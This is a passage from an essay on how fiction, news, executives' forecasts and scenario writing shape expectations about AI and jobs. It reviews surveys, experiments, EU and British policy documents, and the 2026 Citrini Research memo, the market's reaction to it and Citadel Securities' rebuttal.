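People who trusted what they saw on screen were thus less likely to expect machines to take jobs than people who found films unrealistic. Even so, more than twice as many of them chose jobs as chose world domination. The paper's abstract is confusing because it says they were more likely to see AI as an apocalyptic robot than to imagine it taking over jobs, which is true only in comparison with the other group.

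The result makes sense given the titles in the survey. Its 15 films, series and games include *The Terminator*, *Her* and *Star Wars*, where robots attack people, fall in love with them or help them, but seldom put anyone out of work. A survey about *Manna* or *Player Piano* might get different results. People's attitudes to AI could also affect how they respond to the stories, since someone who already likes AI may find a friendly robot more believable. The survey also didn't ask about mass unemployment, which a person may not expect even if they believe AI is able to replace jobs.

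Surveying the same people twice helps show whether their media habits or their attitudes came first. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4 and checked whether people's media habits in March predicted a change in support by the autumn. Following technology news predicted a change, but watching science fiction didn't. People who followed technology news almost daily moved about 0.3 of a point further towards support than those who rarely did.

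Watching science fiction mattered only in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news closely, regular viewers were more favourable to AI than people who never watched, scoring 2.89 against 2.30. But fans who often talked about technology with friends and family scored 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who never did. The researchers suggest that frightening films make better conversation than reassuring ones. That would fit Shiller's theory that stories spread through conversation, but these combinations together explained less than one per cent of the differences in people's views of AI.

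Brewer and colleagues began by asking what first came to mind when people thought of AI. About one in ten mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or its murderous computer network, Skynet. Job loss came to mind for 38 people, or 2 per cent. Fiction had clearly given many Americans an image of AI, but in early 2020 that image was seldom of unemployment.

Patil, Jordan and Hassani (2025) followed opinion over two years in *Are We Becoming More Critical of AI?* Following opinion for longer makes it easier to see when views change, but researchers can't tell whether films changed those views unless they also control who watches what.

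Appio, Platania and colleagues (2025), in *AI narratives in fiction and media*, matched themes from Technovelgy, a website that catalogues inventions in science fiction, with a large database of news coverage. They conclude that works of fiction "significantly inform and reflect" society's hopes and concerns. But a theme shared by fiction and the news is equally good evidence that fiction shapes those hopes and concerns and that it reflects them. Experts quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular culture had polarised views of AI and distracted people from what it can do now. They may be right, but they were giving their impression of what other people think.

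### Experiments

In an experiment, researchers assign reading at random, so any later difference between large groups probably comes from the reading. Shiller lists controlled experiments of this kind in marketing, journalism, education, health and charitable giving, in which people responded strongly to stories. In a well-known study from 2000, which Nader and colleagues cite, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that readers who became more absorbed in a story held beliefs closer to it afterwards. Stories about automation probably influence beliefs too.

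In 2021, Bingaman and three co-authors came close to testing the effects of fiction about AI. As Brewer and colleagues describe the experiment, participants saw either menacing images, including Skynet and the film villain Ultron, or harmless helper robots. They also read a text that presented AI either as a means of social progress or as a danger that could get out of control. Support was highest among those who got the hopeful text and the harmless robots, and lowest among those who got the alarming text and the menacing images. Although the picture of Skynet drew on a film, it had no plot and did not show anyone losing a job.

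Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang directly tested how expert forecasts, rather than fiction, affect people's expectations about work. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as retraining and basic income.

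People who read any of the forecasts worried slightly more about unemployment, but their views on policy and on when jobs would disappear stayed much the same. The university's article first says that shorter timelines made people a little more anxious, but later reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. The researchers suggest that people found the distant date more believable. If so, a story set in 2050, like the end of *Manna*, could be more persuasive than one set next year.

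This null result deserves some weight because the groups were fairly large. If they were equal, each had 610 people, enough to detect a rise in worry from 50 to 58 per cent about four times out of five. The study could easily have missed a rise of two or three points. The participants also read only one short text, once. Somebody who spends a weekend reading about Jacob in a windowless room might react more strongly, or might decide that it is only a story.

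In experiments in Britain and the United States, Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs varied AI's predicted effect on jobs rather than its timing. Participants read a scenario in which AI either replaced human workers or created new jobs. According to the University of Vienna, those who read about replacement trusted democratic institutions less and were less inclined to take part in political decisions about AI. The difference between the two groups can't show whether reading about replacement lowered trust or reading about new jobs raised it.

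Menon and Zhang call beliefs about automation "stubborn", while Granulo says they are not fixed. The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. A person can read that AI will destroy jobs and feel worse about the government without changing their estimate of when a machine will take over their own work. Neither experiment shows how people felt a month later.

None of these researchers asked participants to read a novel, so their results don't isolate the effect of *Player Piano*, *Manna*, *Folding Beijing* or similar works. A trial that did would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign 3,000 people to read the Burger-G chapters of *Manna*, a factual article making the same claims about software and managers, or a story on another subject. They would ask everyone what they expected of automation before reading, immediately afterwards and three months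 later. Without the factual article, researchers couldn't tell whether readers had responded to the story or to the information in it.

### What people expected in 2026

British opinion in 2026 was about as gloomy as American opinion. Opinium polled four groups between 16 and 29 April for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Seven in ten members of the public were worried about AI's economic effects, half thought its impact would be worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest, according to the university's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

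Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* reports that the survey covered 2,000 members of the public, 1,000 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 500 employers. Among the public, 57 per cent expected widespread unemployment, and only 17 per cent thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it removed. While 7 per cent believed that society would share the gains fairly, around six in ten in almost every group expected them to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Lem and Brain made a similar forecast in their fiction, but people can also reach it by looking at who owns the AI companies.

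Views are similar elsewhere in Europe. Before their experiments, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs analysed answers from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of those countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less active in politics. The survey alone can't show which came first, since people who already distrust the government may also expect the worst from technology. The experiments make it more plausible that fear of job loss is at least part of the cause.

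### News, executives and experience

Shiller blames much of the current fear on the people who build AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted that most white-collar work would be automated within 12 to 18 months. Roytburg writes that both have since retreated from those dates. Shiller suspects that describing a product as dangerously powerful helps sell it. Computing agrees, and argues that the executives meant to frighten investors into putting money into AI but frightened everyone else as well.

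The King's survey appears to support this, because nearly six in ten members of the public agreed with Amodei's prediction. But people can agree with a survey statement without having heard it before. Employers' answers are also hard to square with the theory. Employers must have heard as much from AI executives as anyone, yet nearly half thought AI would create as many jobs as it displaced. They stand to gain from cheaper labour, and 86 per cent said that AI had already made their organisation more productive. People's views probably depend less on what they hear from executives than on whether they expect to dismiss workers or lose their own jobs.

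News coverage could push opinion either way. Brewer and colleagues examined 114 American news stories from 2020 and found that 55 per cent presented AI as a source of progress and 33 per cent as a danger. This may be why people who followed technology news became more favourable towards AI that year. Coverage in 2026 includes far more about layoffs and the shortage of graduate jobs, so following technology news may now have the opposite effect.

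The influence of personal experience is harder to judge. In 2020, women, older people, people with less education and those in rural areas were the most likely to tell Nader and colleagues that AI could replace jobs. Several of these groups also used AI less, so their belief probably didn't come from watching it do their work, though some may have seen a local factory close because of older machines. In 2026, British students were more than twice as likely as the general public to think, wrongly, that graduate vacancies had risen since 2022, yet one in three expected AI to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. Their fear can't have come simply from a belief that vacancies were falling.

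Old novels are unlikely to explain a sudden change in opinion. *Manna* had been online for more than 20 years when the share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 percentage points between 2025 and 2026. A small readership also limits a novel's effect on national opinion. If one adult in 100 read *Manna* in a year and it persuaded one reader in five, national opinion would move by 0.2 percentage points. A film watched by half of all adults would move opinion by 2.5 points if it persuaded only one viewer in 20.

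A novel could have a larger effect if its readers passed the idea on, as in Shiller's model, or if it helped people make sense of later news. Someone who already knows a story in which software fires a worker may take a report about AI and layoffs more seriously. Bingaman's experiment offers some evidence for this, since the alarming text and the menacing robots lowered support for AI most when people saw them together.

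## Fiction among policymakers, technology leaders and investors

A novel with few readers can still have an effect if one of them drafts laws, designs software or manages a pension fund. Fiction's influence on such people is also easier to trace than its influence on the public, because parliaments publish draft laws and stock exchanges record prices.

### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

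In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose laws on robots. Its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), opens with recitals, the lettered reasons for its requests. The first lists Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and "the robot of Karel Čapek, who coined the word", though Čapek credited his brother Josef with coining it. In a later recital, members concluded that the Laws of Robotics, which robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories, must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, since nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

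Basic income appeared only in the earlier versions. A working group of the legal affairs committee delivered a first draft on 31 May 2016, according to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the committee. The committee's own version followed in January 2017 as the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

| Version | Basic income | Taxing robots |
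|---|---|---|
| First draft, May 2016 | Member states should seriously consider it | Companies might have to report how much robots add to their results |
| Committee report, January 2017 | Europe should start a debate that includes its possible introduction | The Commission should examine a tax on robots' work, to support and retrain the unemployed |
| Adopted resolution, February 2017 | No mention | No mention |

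In the adopted text, Parliament asks the Commission only to monitor which jobs robots create and remove, and to study how robots might affect social security. The text passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg socialist who had led work on the report, welcomed the vote but complained that conservative and liberal groups had refused to discuss possible harm to the job market.

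The members who deleted basic income left the Frankenstein recital unchanged. The recital mentions Čapek because he imagined artificial people, but leaves out the unemployed workmen in *R.U.R.* Nothing in these documents suggests that anyone proposed basic income because of a story.

Fiction may have had more effect on another passage, which asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and related fields objected in an open letter that science fiction and sensational news had distorted this view of robots. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a legal commentary, had already joked that it was hard to tell which century had inspired the legislators. But the resolution also gives an ordinary legal reason for the idea: a court may find no person at fault when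 a machine acts on its own. The Commission never proposed electronic persons.

### Two British inquiries

In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* The committee thought films and newspapers had led people to picture AI as humanoid robots, some of them murderous, when most real AI was much more mundane. Researchers had told the committee that these images might provoke a public backlash. It still advised ministers against interfering with how journalists covered AI or promoting a purely positive view of it. On jobs, it wanted the government and industry to pay for retraining. The government absorbed its National Retraining Scheme into another fund in 2020.

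That December, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* with researchers from Cambridge. The report argued that stories could affect what scientists work on, what the public accepts and what governments regulate. It warned that humanoid robots could distract from present problems, which are often harder to turn into a good story. Software that schedules workers' shifts is one example, although Marshall Brain wrote a novella about it. The report suggested that scientists be open about uncertainty, and that the public hear a wider range of stories and have places to discuss them.

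Mostly, more research followed. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who had both worked on the project, sorted about 300 works into four pairs of hopes and fears. One pair is the hope for a life of ease, with machines doing the work, and the fear of becoming obsolete. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* recounts that Cave and his colleagues cited evidence given to the Lords committee when they wrote that AI stories are often "out of kilter with the present state of the technology". There is no sign that either inquiry led to a law or a policy on work.

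### What AI researchers read

For *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They found that literature plays a part in choosing a research topic, choosing a career, forming a community, explaining science to others, thinking about ethics, and imagining how technology and society might develop together.

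This is better evidence than resemblance, because the researchers were describing their own lives. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard call it a pilot study, and twenty people are too few to show how common any of these effects is. Memory is also a poor guide to causes. A child who likes computers may read science fiction and later become a programmer, but would probably have become one without the books.

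Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called Iain M. Banks's Culture novels "formative". That is a stronger statement than Elon Musk's recommendation of the books or Dario Amodei's use of one as an illustration, because it describes an effect on Hassabis himself. But he was talking about life after very capable AI arrives, and the remark doesn't show that the novels changed his view of what will happen to jobs.

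### Novels written for officials

Some writers produce scenario fiction, meaning invented accounts of the future intended mainly to inform or warn decision-makers. One example is *Burn-In* (2020), by P. W. Singer, a defence analyst, and August Cole, a former journalist. Its heroine, FBI agent Lara Keegan, must test a police robot while hunting a terrorist who turns Washington's automated systems against the city. Her husband was a lawyer until software took over his work, and he now does piecework online. The book has hundreds of endnotes on real technologies and research.

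The notes make the machines credible, but not the economic effects. A note can establish that a company has built software for reviewing contracts, but whether lawyers then lose their jobs depends on how many more contracts clients want once reviewing them is cheap. For much the same reason, Brain was right about the speed of a games machine but wrong about the number of shop workers.

Singer and Cole had already briefed military audiences on *Ghost Fleet*, their 2015 novel about a war with China. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to improve America's defences against cyberattacks, opened its report with their short story about the ruin of Washington. This is a clear case of officials using scenario fiction, though the story was about sabotage, not unemployment. The commission already wanted stronger defences, so the story helped to present its case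 but probably didn't create it.

"The Job Savior" deals more directly with job loss. It appears in *AI 2041* (2021), a collection of stories by Chen Qiufan, each followed by an essay by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. In this story, the United States has abandoned a basic income because too many people slid into gambling, drugs and virtual games. Companies now compete to find new work for people displaced by AI. Jennifer, a trainee at one of them, discovers that the jobs a rival is offering are simulations that produce nothing.

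These workers are worse off than Hao Jingfang's Lao Dao, because the rubbish he sorts does need sorting. Lee knew the idea of keeping people busy from *Folding Beijing*, which he had cited in an earlier book, but Chen wrote "The Job Savior" and could have found the idea in many places. In his essay, Lee recommends retraining, redesigning jobs so that people work alongside AI, and encouraging creative and caring work. He invests in AI companies, so he has some influence over which tools get built. There is no public record of an employer or a government changing its plans for workers because of *Burn-In* or "The Job Savior".

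### A memo from June 2028

A much shorter piece of scenario fiction got a faster response. On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023, posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". In the preface, Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The main part, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has just reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak.

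The memo blames a "human intelligence displacement spiral", which works as follows:

1. AI becomes good enough to write software and do other office work. Companies dismiss staff, and their profits rise.
2. They put part of the savings into more AI. In the memo's example, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million.
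3. Dismissed workers take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 drives for Uber and makes $45,000, and people like her push down the pay of existing drivers.
4. People who still have jobs expect to be next, so they save more.
5. Companies that sell to all these people lose customers. They protect their profits by dismissing more staff and buying more AI.

The trouble then spreads to finance. Software companies default on loans, many of them held by life insurers. Well-paid borrowers with excellent credit records start to miss mortgage payments.

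Steps three to five repeat the demand problem, but with better-paid workers losing their jobs. According to Citrini, white-collar workers hold half of all jobs and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending (spending on things people can do without). It estimates that losing 2 per cent of white-collar jobs would cut this spending by 3 to 4 per cent. But if 2 per cent of average white-collar workers stopped such spending altogether, it would fall by only 1.5 per cent. For Citrini's estimate to hold, either the people who lose their jobs must be far richer than the average white-collar worker, or most of the fall must come from frightened people who are still employed. In the second case, the scenario depends heavily on the kind of fear that Robert Shiller writes about.

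In the memo, politicians argue over two remedies. The first would send cheques to displaced workers, funded by government borrowing and a tax on AI computing. The second would give the public a claim on the profits of AI and pay households a dividend, much like the national mutual fund that Brain proposed in 2003.

### The market on 23 February

American shares fell on the Monday after the memo appeared. The S&P 500 lost 1 per cent and the Nasdaq, which has more technology companies, lost 1.1 per cent. In the Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, Choe (2026) pointed to President Trump's announcement two days earlier of 15 per cent tariffs and to a continuing sell-off of companies that AI might hurt. The report did not mention Citrini.

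Other reporters partly blamed the memo. The Edge Singapore noted that shares in delivery and payment companies fell as Citrini set out the risks to them. *Stock Market Update*, from the financial news service Briefing.com, reported pressure on investment firms that own software companies.

| Company | Fall on Monday | In the memo? | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | More than 6.5% | Yes | Tariffs and general worry about AI |
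| American Express | More than 6.5% | Yes | Tariffs and general worry about AI |
| KKR, an investment firm | 8.9% | Yes | Another firm, Blue Owl, had limited withdrawals the week before |
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Anthropic said its AI could help modernise COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM machines |
| CrowdStrike, a security company | 9.8% | No | Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws |
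| United Airlines | 5.2% | No | A snowstorm had cancelled thousands of flights |
| Novo Nordisk, a drug maker | 16.4% | No | A disappointing drug trial |

The best evidence for the memo's effect is the fall in DoorDash and American Express shares. The two largest falls in the table were unrelated to Citrini. DoorDash delivers meals and American Express issues credit cards, so little news would hurt both much more than the rest of the market. Citrini had called DoorDash the "poster child" for companies that AI agents would undercut, and had said that American Express would suffer most among the card companies. A careful study would compare every company in the memo with similar companies outside it, but even without one, it is hard to believe that the memo had no effect on these two shares.

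The memo's effect on the whole market is much less certain. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, wrote at midday in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that the memo was "said to be" the immediate cause, but also noted that the S&P 500 had opened roughly level and even risen briefly. The timing doesn't help much to separate the memo's effect from that of the tariffs, because investors could have read about both before trading began. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the Nasdaq gained 1.1 per cent on Tuesday, and that Anthropic's announcement that it planned to work with existing software companies helped shares to recover.

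Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first such dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the memo "may have played a role". He compared it with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which he said had panicked thousands of already nervous listeners. Media historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, and the memo's effect may have been exaggerated too.

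### Citadel Securities' rebuttal

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied on the Tuesday with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the strategist Frank Flight. The paper starts with current data. Unemployment was 4.28 per cent, job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent on the year, and the share of people using AI at work every day was fairly steady. These figures are evidence that the crisis had not begun, but Citrini had written the same.

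Flight's second argument is about how fast AI will spread. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from them. AI also needs chips and electricity. If companies tried to replace office workers all at once, computing would become more expensive, and they would stop wherever a person was cheaper. This would slow replacement, but only slightly at the memo's prices. An AI agent costs $200 a month, compared with $15,000 for the manager whose work it does, so the price of computing would have to rise more than 75-fold before the manager was cheaper.

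His third argument is that output can't keep rising while total demand collapses, because everything a country produces counts in national accounts as spending by consumers, companies, the government or foreigners. Pierre Yared, the acting head of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, also accused the memo of breaking basic accounting rules and called it "an interesting piece of science fiction", according to Claims Journal.

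This counts against Citrini's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates. It doesn't refute the whole scenario, because the economy in the memo is shrinking by early 2027, and output per hour can rise while total output falls. If people work 10 per cent fewer hours and produce 6 per cent more in each, output drops by nearly 5 per cent.

Citrini has more difficulty accounting for where the money goes. In the memo, labour's share of national income drops from 56 to 46 per cent. With the American economy at roughly $32 trillion, that moves about $3 trillion a year from workers to owners. Yet the largest technology companies still spend only $600 billion to $800 billion a year on data centres, about the same as Flight's figure of $650 billion for 2026. So the owners must leave most of the extra $3 trillion unspent. Flight concedes that owners would spend a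 smaller share of it than workers would, but says they would still spend some.

Citrini's own examples make this harder to believe. In the memo, competition from AI forces software companies to give discounts and cuts many estate agents' commissions from 2.5 per cent or more to under 1 per cent. On a $500,000 house, a buyer would save at least $7,500, and could spend it on something else. Krugman argues that lower prices generally leave other people with more to spend. He allows one exception, where people who lose from AI might have so much debt that they have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, but he sees no evidence for this. Citrini tries to describe that case in its pages on mortgages, which are the part of the memo most worth checking against real household accounts.

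In *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Lichtenberg (2026) sides with Flight but reports a partial defence of Citrini. During Britain's Industrial Revolution, output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated, a period the economic historian Robert Allen named "Engels' pause". That precedent supports the fear that owners will keep the gains, but gives less support to the fear of collapse, because British factory owners reinvested much of their profit and the economy kept growing.

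Ten months later, American office employment has weakened. The Burning Glass Institute found that employers had mainly left jobs unfilled, whereas in Citrini's memo they lay off workers in successive rounds.

### Whether Citrini borrowed from fiction

The memo names no novel or story, and its preface says it isn't "AI doomer fan-fiction". The memo credits the idea to Alap Shah, an investor and co-author. According to a summary of *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, van Geelen noticed software shares, private equity and bonds moving in similar directions and built a scenario to explain why. He gave the scenario a 10 to 15 per cent chance of happening.

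The memo does allude to an older thought experiment about AI. Its agents go looking for "bigger paperclips", a joking reference to Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. That example is about controlling AI rather than about wages.

The idea that companies lose customers when they replace workers with machines is older than any of these works. Lem's factory owners lose their customers by dismissing their workers, and Citrini points out that machines spend nothing on luxuries. People were already telling a version of this as an anecdote in the 1950s. Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, recalled that a Ford official showed him some new automatic machines and asked how he would collect union dues from them. Reuther asked in return how the company would sell them cars. Anyone who thinks about wages and sales long enough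 can reach the same idea, so its appearance in several works isn't evidence that one writer borrowed from another.

The memo's form also has a long history. Book and Film Globe's *The Sci Fi Short Story That Rocked Wall Street* places the memo among dystopian stories and political essays about the future. Citrini used invented Bloomberg headlines to make speculation look documented, as Singer and Cole do with endnotes.

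### Whether such stories mislead policymakers

Part of the case against using stories in policy is that they can draw attention to the wrong problems. One of the scholars interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* gave "embodied robots taking our jobs" as an example of the extremes in popular stories about AI. A minister with that picture in mind may prepare for robots in factories and overlook graduates who can't find a first office job.

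Detail is also misleading, because each convincing particular makes a scenario easier to believe even though it makes the scenario less likely to happen as told. Flight lists five things that would all have to occur for AI to cause a lasting collapse in demand: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of workers, no help from government, little new investment and no limit on computing. If each had a 65 per cent chance and they were independent, all five would occur together only about 12 per cent of the time. They aren't independent, since fast adoption and wide replacement would probably come together, which would raise that figure. But governments become more likely to help as unemployment rises, and Salman Ahmed of the investment firm Fidelity International told reporters he expected them to.

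Dillon and Claire Craig, who had both worked on the Royal Society report, make the opposite case in *Storylistening* (2021). They want governments to treat stories as evidence, alongside science and statistics. They say stories can show how a situation looks to other people, reveal what holds a group together, act as models of how something works, and help people think ahead. A story doesn't have to be true to do this, any more than an economist's simplified model does.

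*Folding Beijing*, for example, lets an official see the same decision about waste machines from the banquet table and from Lao Dao's side of the city, which employment statistics would not. A reader can also use the story as a model and ask what would happen if the city bought the machines and paid the sorters anyway. But to learn how many sorters would find other work, the official would need someone to count them.

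A story can raise a useful question even if it can't help answer it, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. Citrini's memo, for example, raises a sensible question about tax. The American government depends on income and payroll taxes, and in the memo its receipts fall 12 per cent below forecast just as more people need help. Officials could test that possibility with real tax records, whether or not they believe the memo's 38 per cent fall in share prices.

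The best-known example of a story used in this way comes from computer security. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked the country's most senior general whether that could really happen. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory*, the general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

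No comparable case has come to light for a story about job loss. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, described a possible "jobless boom" on 17 February 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI doomsday where many workers are 'essentially unemployable' is totally possible*). Citrini published its memo five days later. Two days after the memo, another governor, Lisa Cook, warned that the central bank might not be able to counter unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation. Her speech was the latest in a series on AI by the bank's officials (Curran, 2026, *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*). The governor who did respond to the memo, Christopher Waller, said it overstated the threat to jobs.
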